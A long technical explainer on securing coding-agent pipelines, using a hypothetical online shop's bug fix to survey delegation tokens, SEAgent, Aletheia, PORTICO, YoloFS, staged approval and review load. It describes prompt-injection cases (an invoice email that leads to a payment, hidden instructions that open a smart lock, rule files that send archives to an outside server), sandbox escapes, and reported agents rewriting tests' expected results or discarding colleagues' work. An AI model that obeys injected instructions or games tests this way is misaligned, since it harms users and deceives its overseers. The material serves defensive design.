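The formula limits single actions but not dangerous combinations of them, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an email. Surapani and colleagues identify the lack of limits on such combinations as one of the main gaps in the field. They also describe narrowing authority at each handover as an intuition found in a few early proposals, not a settled consensus.

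### An invoice summary that becomes a payment

Surapani and colleagues trace how a limit can get lost between agents, using a hypothetical office assistant:

1. A user authorizes an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains untrusted text.
3. The text asks for something else, such as a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance subagent but doesn't pass on the restriction to reading.
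5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The payment service can confirm who called it, but not that a stranger's email prompted the call.

Every authentication check succeeds, but the payment breaks the delegation rule because the task needed only read access. Although the user's request included this restriction, no component enforces it, and the finance subagent's credential allows payments.

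If the subagent had to exchange the orchestrator's read-only token for its own, a server that only narrows tokens would refuse to issue one that allows payments. Surapani and colleagues also discuss macaroons, tokens to which any holder can add restrictions. An orchestrator could add a time limit, a task number or a permitted recipient before passing the token on. Someone still has to turn "summarize the invoices" into a read-only token at the start, and the survey found no widely adopted vocabulary for doing this.

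### SEAgent: rules about paths between agents

A different remedy is to check how a request reached the tool. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control, meaning that the system enforces central rules that individual programs can't waive.

To use SEAgent, someone first labels each agent, tool and database. A tool's labels include how sensitive its action is and whether its output is trusted. As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph with an arrow for each message, tool call and result. Before a tool runs, it compares the path that led to the call with a list of forbidden patterns.

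In one example, a user installs a third-party search agent with hidden instructions to ask the smart-lock agent to open the front door before each search. The search agent has no access to the lock, but the lock agent does and obeys the request. SEAgent blocks this with a rule that no path from an unverified agent may lead to a tool above low sensitivity, however many trusted agents are in between. A similar rule would stop the invoice payment, because that path begins with an outside email.

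On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time without a defense and never with SEAgent. There is much less evidence for groups of agents. Ji and colleagues tested the confused-deputy attack only as a case study because they found no large benchmark for it. They also ran SEAgent on a multi-agent benchmark to measure speed and task completion, but without labels or rules, so the results don't show how often it would block legitimate work in multi-agent systems.

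That question matters for the shop because every proper bug fix follows a path from a stranger's report to a code change. A rule against such paths would block every fix. The team could label a push to a temporary branch low-sensitivity, since nobody uses that code before review, and a release high-sensitivity. SEAgent's standard rules also depend on which agents exchanged messages, not on what the messages contained, so the reading worker's answer in four fixed fields would be as untrusted as a free-text summary.

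The labels don't change during a run, which makes decisions predictable but can make them crude. In one test, SEAgent blocked two harmless tasks because the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labeled "unfiltered". SEAgent can also prompt the user about a doubtful path, and the user can choose to always allow it. In the shop, that choice would permanently open the path to attackers as well.

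### Permissions for the shop's workers

Lee gives his agents a GitHub token for a single repository. The token lets them read and write code, issues and pull requests, and read the results of automated jobs, commit statuses and basic repository information. He reports that he has not yet needed to give any agent more access than this. Because the shop divides the work, no worker needs all of these permissions, and some need none.

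| Part | What it can use | For how long | What it doesn't get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The model, through its harness; requests for worker tokens from a fixed list | The task | Direct access to code or reports |
| Reading worker | No credential, because the harness fetches the report | – | The issue tracker account |
| Editing worker | Read the checkout repository and push to one branch, through the proxy | One hour, renewable | The main branch; other repositories; files that define automated jobs |
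| Testing worker | A read-only account on the package mirror | One test run | Any right to push; the live database |
| Script that opens pull requests | Open a pull request in the checkout repository | One hour | The right to merge |

Each credential lets a worker act on behalf of the developer who assigned the bug. No worker can request the deployment job's credentials. Files that define automated jobs need separate treatment because changing one can make the company's machines run something new. GitHub requires an app to have an additional scope before it can modify these files.

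### Aletheia: removing one permission at a time

The table is a guess about what each worker needs. One way to check it is to remove a permission and see whether the work still succeeds. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a repository's rule files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. An attacker can slip an instruction into such a file.

In one example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, but a rule in a file tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside server first. A model translates the rule into three permissions: read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the server. The agent then does the task once with all three permissions and once with each of them removed, starting every time from the same code, with the rule still in the file. If the renamed function passes its tests without a permission, Aletheia reports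 that permission as unnecessary and the rule as suspicious.

Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious rules in the test and 3 of the 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless rule took 44.35 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. However, every check used GPT-5.5 and the same task, renaming one function. That task needs almost no unusual permissions, so the experiment doesn't show how well Aletheia would separate malicious rules from harmless ones on a task that legitimately needs network access.

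The method also tests each permission on its own, so it can miss that an agent with two interchangeable editing tools needs at least one of them. A failed run doesn't prove that the missing permission was necessary, since the agent may have chosen a bad plan.

The shop could test its own permissions the same way by repeating old bug fixes. Lee's list has six permissions, and GitHub always requires one of them. That leaves five that a team could remove, so each old bug would take six runs. A permission that no old fix needed is a good candidate for removal, though the next fix may be the first to need it.

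### When nobody knows what the task needs

Suppose the editing worker finds, after forty minutes, that the double delivery charge isn't a fault in the checkout code. The checkout calls a pricing library in another repository, which the worker's token doesn't cover. The delegation rule couldn't have settled this in advance, because nobody knew what access the task would need when it began. The team could have given the worker access to all 40 repositories at the start. Otherwise, it can let the task fail or let the worker ask for more access.

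*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, which handles such requests and revokes the permission afterwards. Before the task, someone writes a contract that lists what the agent has from the start, what it may request, what ends each grant and what is always forbidden. For the shop, the contract could list the pricing library as something the agent may request. The agent can choose from the listed requests but can't add new ones.

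If a request meets the conditions, PORTICO gives the agent a handle, a reference that works only for the requested file and type of access. The handle becomes invalid when the subtask closes, for example because the tests pass. The signal that closes the subtask has to come from a trusted source, such as a test program that PORTICO started itself or a person's approval. A statement by the model that it has finished doesn't count, so a hijacked agent can't extend or close a grant through its own statements.

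Most of the experiments used Qwen3-Coder 30B. On 37 tasks, many of which required something outside the initial permissions, the agent succeeded in 21% of runs when it couldn't request more permissions, 87% when it could, and 97% with broad access from the start. But with broad access it exceeded the task's limits in about 8% of runs, while with PORTICO it never did. Runs were scored against the same contract that PORTICO enforced, so this result shows that enforcement worked but doesn't show whether the contracts set the right limits.

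To isolate the effect of revoking permissions, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never revoked them. Both completed all ten runs. When the agent later tried to use an expired permission, PORTICO blocked it all ten times and the other version allowed it all ten times, which follows almost directly from the design. The effect on task completion is more informative. In 42 combinations of a real repository task and a model, agents completed 31 with revocation and all 42 without it. Some contracts ended a grant too early, and some agents didn't request it again.

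PORTICO can't remove what an agent has already read from its context, so a secret read under a grant stays there after the grant closes. Revocation is therefore more useful for restricting writes than reads.

### For and against asking midway

The main reason to let workers ask for more permissions is that it makes narrow starting permissions practical. If an agent succeeds only one time in five under its limits, an impatient team will soon remove them. A request made midway through a task is also better informed than a guess at the start, because by then the worker can name the file it needs. The requests need not be constant, since in one set of 20 PORTICO tasks the agent needed about one extra grant per task.

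However, the worker requests extra authority after reading the bug report, which may have hijacked it. A hijacked worker can give a reason just as plausible as a legitimate one, and if requests are always granted, the initial limit mostly causes delay. Having a person decide doesn't remove the problem, because it brings back the weakness of permission prompts. Surapani and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests may also choose "remember my approval", which makes a temporary permission permanent. They recommend showing the person the exact operation, the data involved and the sources that influenced the request, and letting them grant less than the agent asked for.

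A fixed list of possible requests addresses part of the objection, since it limits what a hijacked worker can obtain. But PORTICO can then handle only needs that someone foresaw, so a worker that needs the pricing library has to stop if nobody put it on the list.

Most teams would probably do well to grant read access more freely than write access. The shop could automatically let a worker read listed repositories, as long as it can't send the code elsewhere, and ask a developer before allowing any change to the pricing library. The developer might also prefer to give that change to a new worker that has never seen the customer's report. The new worker would have to investigate the problem again, but a stranger's text could reach it only through the description it receives.

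### Signing keys and audit trails

When something goes wrong, the team needs to know which agent acted, for whom and with what permission. If agents share an account, all the records show the same name. Surapani and colleagues argue that a team should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, compare it with what that person delegated, and dispute it afterwards.

Git records an author for each commit (a saved set of changes), but the author's name is only text in a settings file, which an agent can edit. A cryptographic signature is better evidence of who made a commit because producing one requires a private key. Lee therefore gives his agents their own signing key and adds "(agent)" to his name on their commits. He registers the key with GitHub for signing only. If it were also valid for logging in, the agents could use it to reach every repository his account can access.

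His arrangement separates his agents' work from his own, but it doesn't show which agent made a commit, because both of his sandboxes use the same key. The shop could give each worker its own key. Even then, a signature would show only that whoever signed the commit could use the key, so a hijacked worker could still produce valid signatures.

Signatures also cover only commits. The credential proxy is a good place to log other actions, because each request passes through it and the worker can't edit the proxy's records. Each entry should include the task, worker, developer, operation and decision. When a worker's job ends, the team should disable its identity but keep the record of it, or the old log entries will point to an account that no longer exists.

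Keeping the whole chain is harder when a request passes through several agents. A token from an exchange can list earlier actors as well as the current one, but the standard has no common rules for preserving that list across several exchanges or for checking it, according to Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026). Their draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, proposes such rules. Another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), proposes a consistent way to describe an agent acting for a user across several token formats. Until services agree on a way to do this, a company can keep the full chain in its own proxy's log, but an outside service may see only the last agent in it.

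## From the agent's workspace to production

After the editing worker corrects the delivery charge, the new code still has to reach the shop's customers, but the worker shouldn't be able to release it itself. The team can prevent that by treating the fix as a staged change, which is finished work that has no effect outside the workspace until a separate authority accepts it. Tests can run on the new code while customers keep using the old version. If the team rejects the fix, it only has to delete the workspace.

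The person or program that accepts changes has to be outside the worker's control. Otherwise, an instruction hidden in a bug report could make the worker accept its own changes.

### Staging, backup and rollback

Staging happens before a change takes effect. Rollback returns a system to an earlier state after a change has taken effect, and a backup is a copy of an earlier state stored somewhere else. If a faulty checkout goes live for an hour, the team can roll back the code and recover lost records from a backup, but some customers will already have paid the wrong amount. Finding the fault while the change was still staged would have prevented those incorrect payments.

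A "staging environment" is something different, a test copy of the live system. A change running there can still affect the outside world, for example if the test copy sends real emails.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* why Git is an unreliable backup for agents, even though it stores every committed version. Git tracks only the files a team has chosen, which often excludes the sensitive ones, and it misses everything outside the repository. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent may be able to delete. A copy on the code-hosting site survives that deletion unless the worker's token can delete the copy too.

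### The delivery fix, step by step

| Step | Who can act | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Export as a patch | The harness | No changes outside the repository or to sensitive files |
| Apply to a clean copy | The script that opens pull requests | The patch fits the current main branch |
| Run CI | A disposable machine without production secrets | The code builds and the tests pass |
| Approve | A developer who did not assign the bug | The diff and test results for one exact version |
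| Merge | The code-hosting site | That version has the required approval and test results |
| Deploy | The deployment job | The package comes from the main branch |
| Release gradually | The deployment job | Errors and delivery charges among the first customers |
| Roll back | The deployment job or the developer on duty | The old version still works with the current data |

A patch is a diff saved in a form that another program can apply. It contains the corrected checkout code but not the rest of the workspace, such as downloaded packages, build results and git's settings. The harness should create the patch in a fresh sandbox, because git reads settings from the folder it works in and the worker may have changed them.

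The script that opens pull requests applies the patch to a clean copy of the main branch and pushes the result as a new branch. Because the script does the pushing, it needs push permission and the editing worker does not. If another developer has changed the same lines in the meantime, the patch won't apply, and the orchestrator has to assign the bug again.

Unapproved code running in CI, including every package it installs, can read any secret on the machine. The shop therefore gives the machine invented orders and a test account with the payment company. The machine also can't write to any cache that later jobs use, because a shared cache connected Cline's sorting job to its release tokens. A few tests may need a real secret, such as one that checks whether the payment company accepts the shop's live login. The team can run those tests after approval, though it will find any faults they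 reveal later.

The main branch is protected, so it accepts changes only after required checks and approvals. These rules must also apply to administrators, because if the senior developer's account can skip the checks, so can any program that runs under that account.

After the merge, a build job turns the main branch into a package, and a deployment job copies it to the web servers. The team keeps these jobs separate because building runs scripts from the project and its dependencies, while copying does not. The cloud provider issues credentials for the web servers only to the deployment job. No agent has an identity the provider accepts, so neither the orchestrator nor a worker can deploy anything, even if it follows an injected instruction.

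The deployment job first sends a small share of customers to the new version. Suppose the shop takes 1,000 orders a day and starts with 1%, or ten orders. If the new version still charges everyone twice, the first order will show the error. If it fails only for one order in a hundred, such as those paid with a gift card, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 10% with ten orders (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 63% with 100. A small shop therefore has to wait longer at each stage than a large one. It also has to compare the delivery charges themselves, since a wrong charge may not produce an error message.

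If the charges look wrong, the deployment job can restore the previous package without a new review, because the team has already approved that version. The job should accept only recent versions, or an attacker could use it to bring back an old security flaw. Rollback restores only the code, so the shop has to refund affected customers separately.

### Files that the developer's own programs run

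The reviewing developer may open the branch on a laptop to try the fix before approving it. Some project files control which programs the developer's editor starts, how it runs the tests or what it does when the folder opens. The workspace is therefore one of the worker's outputs, and it can affect what runs on the laptop even if the worker never sends a message or runs a command outside its sandbox.

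*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reported that in four widely used coding tools, trusted programs outside the sandbox could run, or act on, what a confined agent had written. The vendors have fixed most of the flaws, but Google lowered the severity of the two in its Antigravity editor because it considered them difficult to exploit. The researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells a product that monitors such handovers from agents to trusted programs.

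One defense is to treat any configuration file that can start a program as sensitive. The harness can make these files read-only for the editing worker, or require a person to explicitly approve any patch that changes one. Both options rely on a list of such files, and every new editor extension may add another kind. Cohen and colleagues object to sandboxes that block only a list of known dangers because the list is always incomplete, and a list of sensitive files has the same weakness.

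A stronger defense is to run the helper programs under the same limits as the agent. In the shop, the developer would open the branch in a disposable sandbox, where the editor's extensions and test tools can reach no more than the worker could. The team then doesn't need to know which file is dangerous, but the work is less convenient because the developer's usual logins and tools aren't available in the sandbox.

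Cohen and colleagues also recommend recording whether each file came from the user, the repository or the agent. For each file the worker changes, the harness can save the name and a fingerprint (a short code calculated from the file's contents, which changes if they do). A program on the laptop could then ask for confirmation before running one of those files. The record has to include every file the worker's commands produced as well as those it edited directly, because a single build command can create thousands of files.

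Exporting a patch filters out files left over in the workspace, but it doesn't help if the dangerous file is in the patch. After a merge, that file reaches every developer who updates their copy of the project.

### Approval for one exact version

Suppose a developer approves the delivery fix, the script then pushes a revised patch, and someone merges the pull request. Customers would then get code that the developer never saw. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that an attacker can use this gap to add dangerous code just before a merge.

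Git gives each commit an identifier calculated from its contents and history, so changing any line changes the identifier. Reviewers can therefore approve one specific commit, and their approval should lapse as soon as the pull request contains a different one.

GitHub's *About protected branches* describes two approval settings for pull requests. One dismisses existing approvals when someone pushes new commits. The other requires someone other than the person who made the latest push to approve it. GitHub recommends the first if a team worries about unapproved content entering an approved pull request.

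The second setting offers less protection when agents write the code. If a script pushes the branch under its own account, the developer who assigned the bug counts as a different person and may approve the result, so only one person is involved instead of the intended two. The shop has to add its own rule that whoever assigned a bug can't approve the fix.

An approval can also become outdated without a new push. A diff compares the branch with the merge base, usually the version from which the work started. If the merge base changes and brings in new code, the merge may no longer add what the reviewer approved. GitHub announced in *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) that approvals would lapse in this case for teams that dismiss outdated approvals. It also stopped combining approvals from separate pull requests, because doing so had sometimes allowed a merge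 into a protected branch with no approved pull request.

Test results go out of date in the same way. The delivery fix and another developer's discount feature may each pass the tests alone but charge the wrong total when combined. CI should therefore test the combined code before it reaches the main branch.

A time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw occurs when a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program acts on the old result. Agents are prone to this because time passes between tool calls while the model reasons. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduces TOCTOU-Bench, built from the 66 AgentDojo tasks that needed at least two tool calls. Lilienthal and Hong manually labeled 56 of these as vulnerable because a later call relied on something an earlier call had read, such as a calendar entry, that could change in between.

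They tried three defenses with GPT-4o:

- A model rewrote each request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- A monitor compared the agent's tool calls with a list of risky pairs and stopped the second call. It detected 14% of the vulnerable plans that the agent produced.
- The harness fused a risky pair of tools into one. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average time between check and use from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

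With all three together, the share of executed trajectories (complete runs of a task) that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three of the 66 tasks. The 12% is surprisingly low, given that the hand labels marked 55 of 66 plans as vulnerable. It may include only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is about eight, or 12% of 66. The study counted opportunities for attack in office, banking and travel tasks, so it doesn't show how often attacks on a coding agent would succeed.

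Shortening the gap also helps less in code review, where hours can pass between approval and merge. Tying each check to a commit identifier works no matter how long the wait is. Similarly, before copying a package, the deployment job can compare the package's fingerprint with the one the build job recorded.

### File systems that hold changes back

The steps so far protect the shop's live system. An agent on a developer's laptop can do damage much earlier by editing or deleting real files. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents misusing files, across 13 harnesses. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, and the rest described a working attack or a weakness.

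Among the incidents and working attacks, 42% affected something outside the project. In 68% of the cases where the report described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In 40% of the cases where it was clear whether the user could recover the loss, at least part of the loss was permanent. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute, so these figures describe reported cases and can't show how often agents cause harm.

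The proposed remedy, YoloFS, is a layer between the agent's commands and the computer's real files. Commands run on what looks like a normal set of folders, but YoloFS stores their changes separately and logs them. After each command, it takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. The agent can't accept its own changes; at the end, the user reviews those that remain and accepts or discards them.

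YoloFS also applies rules to reading, because undoing changes doesn't protect a secret that the agent has already read. By default, it pauses a command that tries to open a file in the user's home folder and asks the user about that file. The prompt shows the file and the operation, which are easier to judge than a long command.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the task. For example, when an installation script overwrote the project's settings, the agent judged the new ones "safe and expected for a dependency installation". The changes remained staged, so a user could have rejected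 them, but the experiment didn't test whether users would. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made missing files easy to notice.

On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS (99%) as without it (98%), and the average number of user interactions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4 with YoloFS.

Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, borrows transactions from databases, where a group of changes either takes effect completely or not at all. The sandbox copies the workspace before running a command that might change files, and restores the copy if the command reports an error. This worked in all 20 attempts in Yan's own tests. However, if a command deletes the wrong folder and reports success, the sandbox does not restore the copy.

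The tests covered ten scenarios and used a very small model. Yan reports a 14.5% slowdown, but also reports that installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 with it, which is a slowdown of about 39%. The sandbox blocked every command on its list of destructive ones, but this is little evidence of how it handles commands that aren't on the list. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 such lists from real projects, in which 69.0% to 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass.

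A sandbox's state includes running programs as well as files. If the testing worker has a test database running and the harness restores only the files, the database may still hold records in memory that no longer match them. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) restores files and running programs together. It saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint, which averaged about 12% of memory and 0.005% of files per step in the paper's measurements. It restored a checkpoint in 1.86 milliseconds on average, while two existing sandboxes took 425 and 644 milliseconds on the same machine.

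DeltaBox's developers also ran these tests themselves. They built it for agents that try many solutions and often backtrack, and for training models. It makes failed attempts easy to discard but doesn't select which attempt to accept.

### Actions that leave the sandbox

None of these systems can undo a sent email. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a transaction for agents as a bounded piece of work whose effects the system rolls back or compensates for if the work fails. Compensating means taking a second action that offsets the first, such as refunding a payment. Some actions can't be offset, so the only safe choice is to wait before taking them.

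Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, sort tool calls by whether the system can delay or reverse them. Applied to the shop, the sorting might look like this:

| Kind of effect | Example in the shop | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The system can hold it back | An edit to a file in the workspace | Apply it if the work succeeds, otherwise discard it |
| The system can reverse it | A reservation on a shared test server | Make it at once and cancel it if the work fails |
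| Nobody can reverse it | An email to a customer | Send it only after the whole piece of work succeeds |

In the Atomix paper's test with emails, the system stopped all 500 that shouldn't have gone out and released all 500 that should have. This depends on someone having put each tool in the right row. Even then, two irreversible actions can't take effect as a single step, so the shop may send the email and then find that the payment company rejects the refund the email promised.

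Holding an agent's actions until the end of a task also allows them to be checked together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a log containing a secret key, summarizes it and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks ordinary, but the message may reveal the key. The Cordon system records which results came from which earlier ones, holds local changes and outgoing messages, and checks them together before releasing anything. When Chen, Dong and colleagues tested it on 45 risky workflows, it stopped every violation in time, while checks modeled on existing defenses stopped 14. Cordon can't recall a message after releasing it.

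### A change to the checks themselves

Suppose the delivery tests fail because the CI machine uses an outdated list of postal zones, and the editing worker proposes a new CI configuration. If CI reads its configuration from the proposed branch, the worker controls which tests its own change has to pass.

For this reason, the harness rejects any ordinary patch that contains CI configuration. The worker can report that the configuration needs an update, and a developer then makes the change in a separate pull request. The person responsible for the build machines must approve it. CI checks the request using the configuration already on the main branch, so the new configuration would otherwise go untested until the merge. The team therefore tries it first in a spare repository that has no secrets.

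The review rules belong in the code-hosting site's settings, where no agent's token can change them. Some projects also keep a file in the repository that lists who must approve changes to each folder. The harness should treat that file as sensitive too.

Tests are harder to protect because they are ordinary code, and a good bug fix usually adds one. The reports collected by Zhong and colleagues include cases where agents changed a test's expected result instead of correcting the program. CI can run the old tests from the main branch alongside the new ones and list every old test that the patch alters. A developer has to decide whether to accept those changes, because an old test may fail only because it was written to expect the bug, such as a double charge.

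### A new dependency

Suppose the worker fixes a rounding problem in the delivery charge by adding a small public package. The diff may show only a few new lines, but they bring in the package's code, and often its dependencies, which the reviewer doesn't see. Some packages also run a script when they are installed, and CI installs them before the review.

The limits on the CI machine contain that first run. The machine can reach only the package mirror, and a developer must add the package to the mirror before CI can install it. The developer can check who publishes the package and whether the shop needs it for a few lines of arithmetic.

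The team also needs to pin the version it approves. A commit identifier covers the shop's code, but if that code specifies "the latest version" of a package, the build after approval may include something different from what CI tested. A lock file prevents this by listing the exact version and fingerprint of every package, but it doesn't show whether a package was already harmful when CI tested it.

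Delaying the use of new versions protects against some compromised releases. A mirror with a one-week delay would not have supplied Cline's altered release, which the company withdrew within hours. The delay would also hold back urgent security fixes, so a developer needs a way to make exceptions.

Once the deployment job releases the new version, the package runs in the live shop with access to customers' orders. A gradual release reveals a package that crashes but not one that quietly copies data. The live servers therefore need their own egress allowlist.

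### A database migration that cannot be undone

A migration is a script that changes the structure of a database. Suppose the double charge happened because the database stores delivery costs in two columns and the checkout adds them together. The worker's fix moves all the costs into one column and deletes the other.

Several of the pipeline's protections fail here. The deployment job can send 1% of customers to the new code, but all the web servers share one database, so the migration affects everyone at once. If the team rolls back the code, the old version queries a column that no longer exists. The team could restore a backup, but the shop would lose every order placed since the backup was made. If the shop takes 1,000 orders spread evenly over the day, and the team discovers the fault at noon and restores a backup from midnight, it would lose about 500 orders.

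The usual solution is to split the migration into three releases. The first adds a new column and writes to both it and the old columns. The second copies the earlier values into the new column and starts reading from it. The team can reverse either release because the old columns are still there and up to date. Some weeks later, the third release stops using the old columns and deletes them. This takes longer and leaves some untidy code in the meantime.

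The deletion then gets its own pull request and runs in a separate job with its own identity, because the ordinary deployment job has no permission to delete columns. A developer starts the separate job by hand after confirming that a recent backup can be restored. The team should also rehearse the migration on a restored copy of the live database, because invented test data rarely includes the odd records that build up over the years. No agent should have access to that copy, since it contains real customers' details.

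A rehearsal shows whether the script runs but not whether anyone still needs the old values. Here the shop still needs them, because orders with a charge in both columns identify the customers who are owed a refund.

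## What a review of the diff can catch

The developer who approves the delivery fix judges it mainly by its diff. If the worker deleted the check for expired discount codes, the diff shows the deletion. But the developer needs to know what the shop will do once the change is live, and can learn only part of that from the diff.

### What a diff leaves out

Two pieces of code can look alike but behave differently. Sumner (2026) gives an example in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. One line of the original contained an assertion, which checks that a value is what the programmer expects. The code inside the assertion also registered a file that Bun needed later. Zig always ran this code. The Rust line looked almost identical, but Rust drops this kind of assertion from the version that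 users get. Bun stopped registering the file, and live reloading broke for some web pages.

A change can also break code that it doesn't touch. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Wasmtime, a program that runs other people's code in a sandbox. A change made one part of Wasmtime expect a new kind of table number, but code outside the diff still passed the old kind, which could point to the wrong table. In the shop, the editing worker might make a function return the delivery charge with tax included. Every line of the diff could be right, but an unchanged invoice page would then add the tax twice.

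Sometimes no single diff contains the flaw. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, mention cases at Airbnb where one pull request added vulnerable code that a feature flag kept switched off, and a later pull request switched it on. A flaw in a new dependency isn't in the shop's diff at all.

A diff also records only edits. Early in the Bun port, agents that shared a folder ran git commands that set aside or discarded each other's unfinished work. Sumner was monitoring them and changed their instructions, but someone who read only the resulting code would not have known about the problem. If the shop's editing worker deletes a colleague's branch and then fixes the delivery charge correctly, the diff shows the fix, but the deletion appears only in the credential proxy's log.

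### Review, testing and static analysis

Static analysis uses a program to examine code without running it, usually by searching for known dangerous patterns. It finds different faults than tests or reviewers do.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review: a person or a model reads the change | A missing permission check; code that solves the wrong problem; an edit nobody asked for | Effects on code the reviewer hasn't opened |
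| Testing: a program runs the code and compares the results with the expected ones | Crashes and wrong results in the tested cases | Cases nobody thought to test |
| Static analysis | Known dangerous patterns, anywhere in the code | Faults that depend on what the code is supposed to do |

Suppose the editing worker removes the check for expired discount codes and also adds a line that writes card numbers to a log file. Static analysis may catch the logging if it has a rule about card data, but its general rules don't cover the expiry of this shop's discount codes. Tests catch the missing check only if one of them uses an expired code, and ordinary tests don't catch the logging because the checkout still works. An attentive reviewer could catch both changes but might miss them in a long diff.

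Static analysis also raises many false alarms. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SecureVibeBench*, checked 120 pieces of agent-written code that a static analysis tool had flagged. About 11% were vulnerable, 39% were risky only under particular conditions, and half had no security problem.

### The security of code that agents write

Those alerts came from an experiment that put agents in situations where human developers had introduced security flaws. Chen and colleagues collected 105 memory-safety flaws (errors in how a program uses memory) from 41 C and C++ projects and traced each flaw to the change that introduced it. They then gave an agent the project as it stood before that change, with a description of the feature the developer had been adding.

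The agent's code had to behave like the developer's version in the project's tests, resist an attack that worked on the original flaw, and trigger no new static-analysis alert. The best combination, the SWE-agent harness with Claude Sonnet 4.5, met all three conditions in 25 of 105 tasks (23.8%). Its code passed the tests in 49 tasks, but in 24 of those it either had the original flaw or triggered a new alert.

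This result shows that passing the tests is weak evidence of security, but it doesn't mean that half of all working agent code is insecure. Chen and colleagues chose only tasks in which a person had already introduced a flaw, and many of the alerts were probably false. Across all the agents, 4.9% of solutions worked and avoided the original flaw but triggered a new alert. This fell to 2.6% when the researchers ignored alerts that the developers' own code also triggered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also a 2025 model, so its score is a poor guide to what current agents write.

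Agents may also be less careful about code than about commands. Rashidi describes RedCode, a benchmark with more than 4,000 cases, in which agents refused risky operating-system actions more often than code with subtle bugs. For example, a worker that would refuse to delete the customer database may still write a query that exposes its data.

### More changes and fewer comments

Agents have also increased the number of changes that need review. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit the use of its AI tools.

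By April 2026, each active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labeled about 90% of them as AI-written. Other things also changed over that period, so He et al. attribute only about a 1.46-fold increase to the AI tools. The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of changes.

| | Before the goal | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
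| Pull requests across the company | 100 (as an index) | 310 |
| People acting as reviewers | 100 (as an index) | 150 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests before the goal, there were 310 at the end. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to 99, and the number without a written comment from a human reviewer rose from about 61 to 245. People reviewed more pull requests in total, but most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. Reviewers may have read the changes carefully before approving them without a comment, but the data can't show how often they did.

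Studies differ on how often pull requests get a review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people at 224 organizations reviewed roughly 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merged almost nothing without a review. It calculated a rate for each project first, so that a few very busy projects could not dominate the result, which may explain part of the difference.

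### What a flat revert rate shows

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that were reverted, or undone by a later change, stayed flat or fell slightly. That share should have risen if weaker review had let in many more obvious faults. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the same repository than with a new feature, at least within two weeks. He and colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

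It is much weaker evidence that quality stayed the same. A team reverts a change only after somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change rather than fix it. Suppose a change to the shop lets any customer see a stranger's order by altering the number in the web address. The page loads normally and no customer complains, so nobody reverts the change. Yang and colleagues point out that a flaw missed in review can persist for years, but the study lasted only 28 months.

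The number of reverts can also grow while the share of changes reverted stays flat. If a company keeps reverting 2% of its changes but triples the number of changes, it has three times as many reverts. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times the earlier level while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. The company they studied may also have used AI first for safer changes, which would keep reverts low for reasons unrelated to review.

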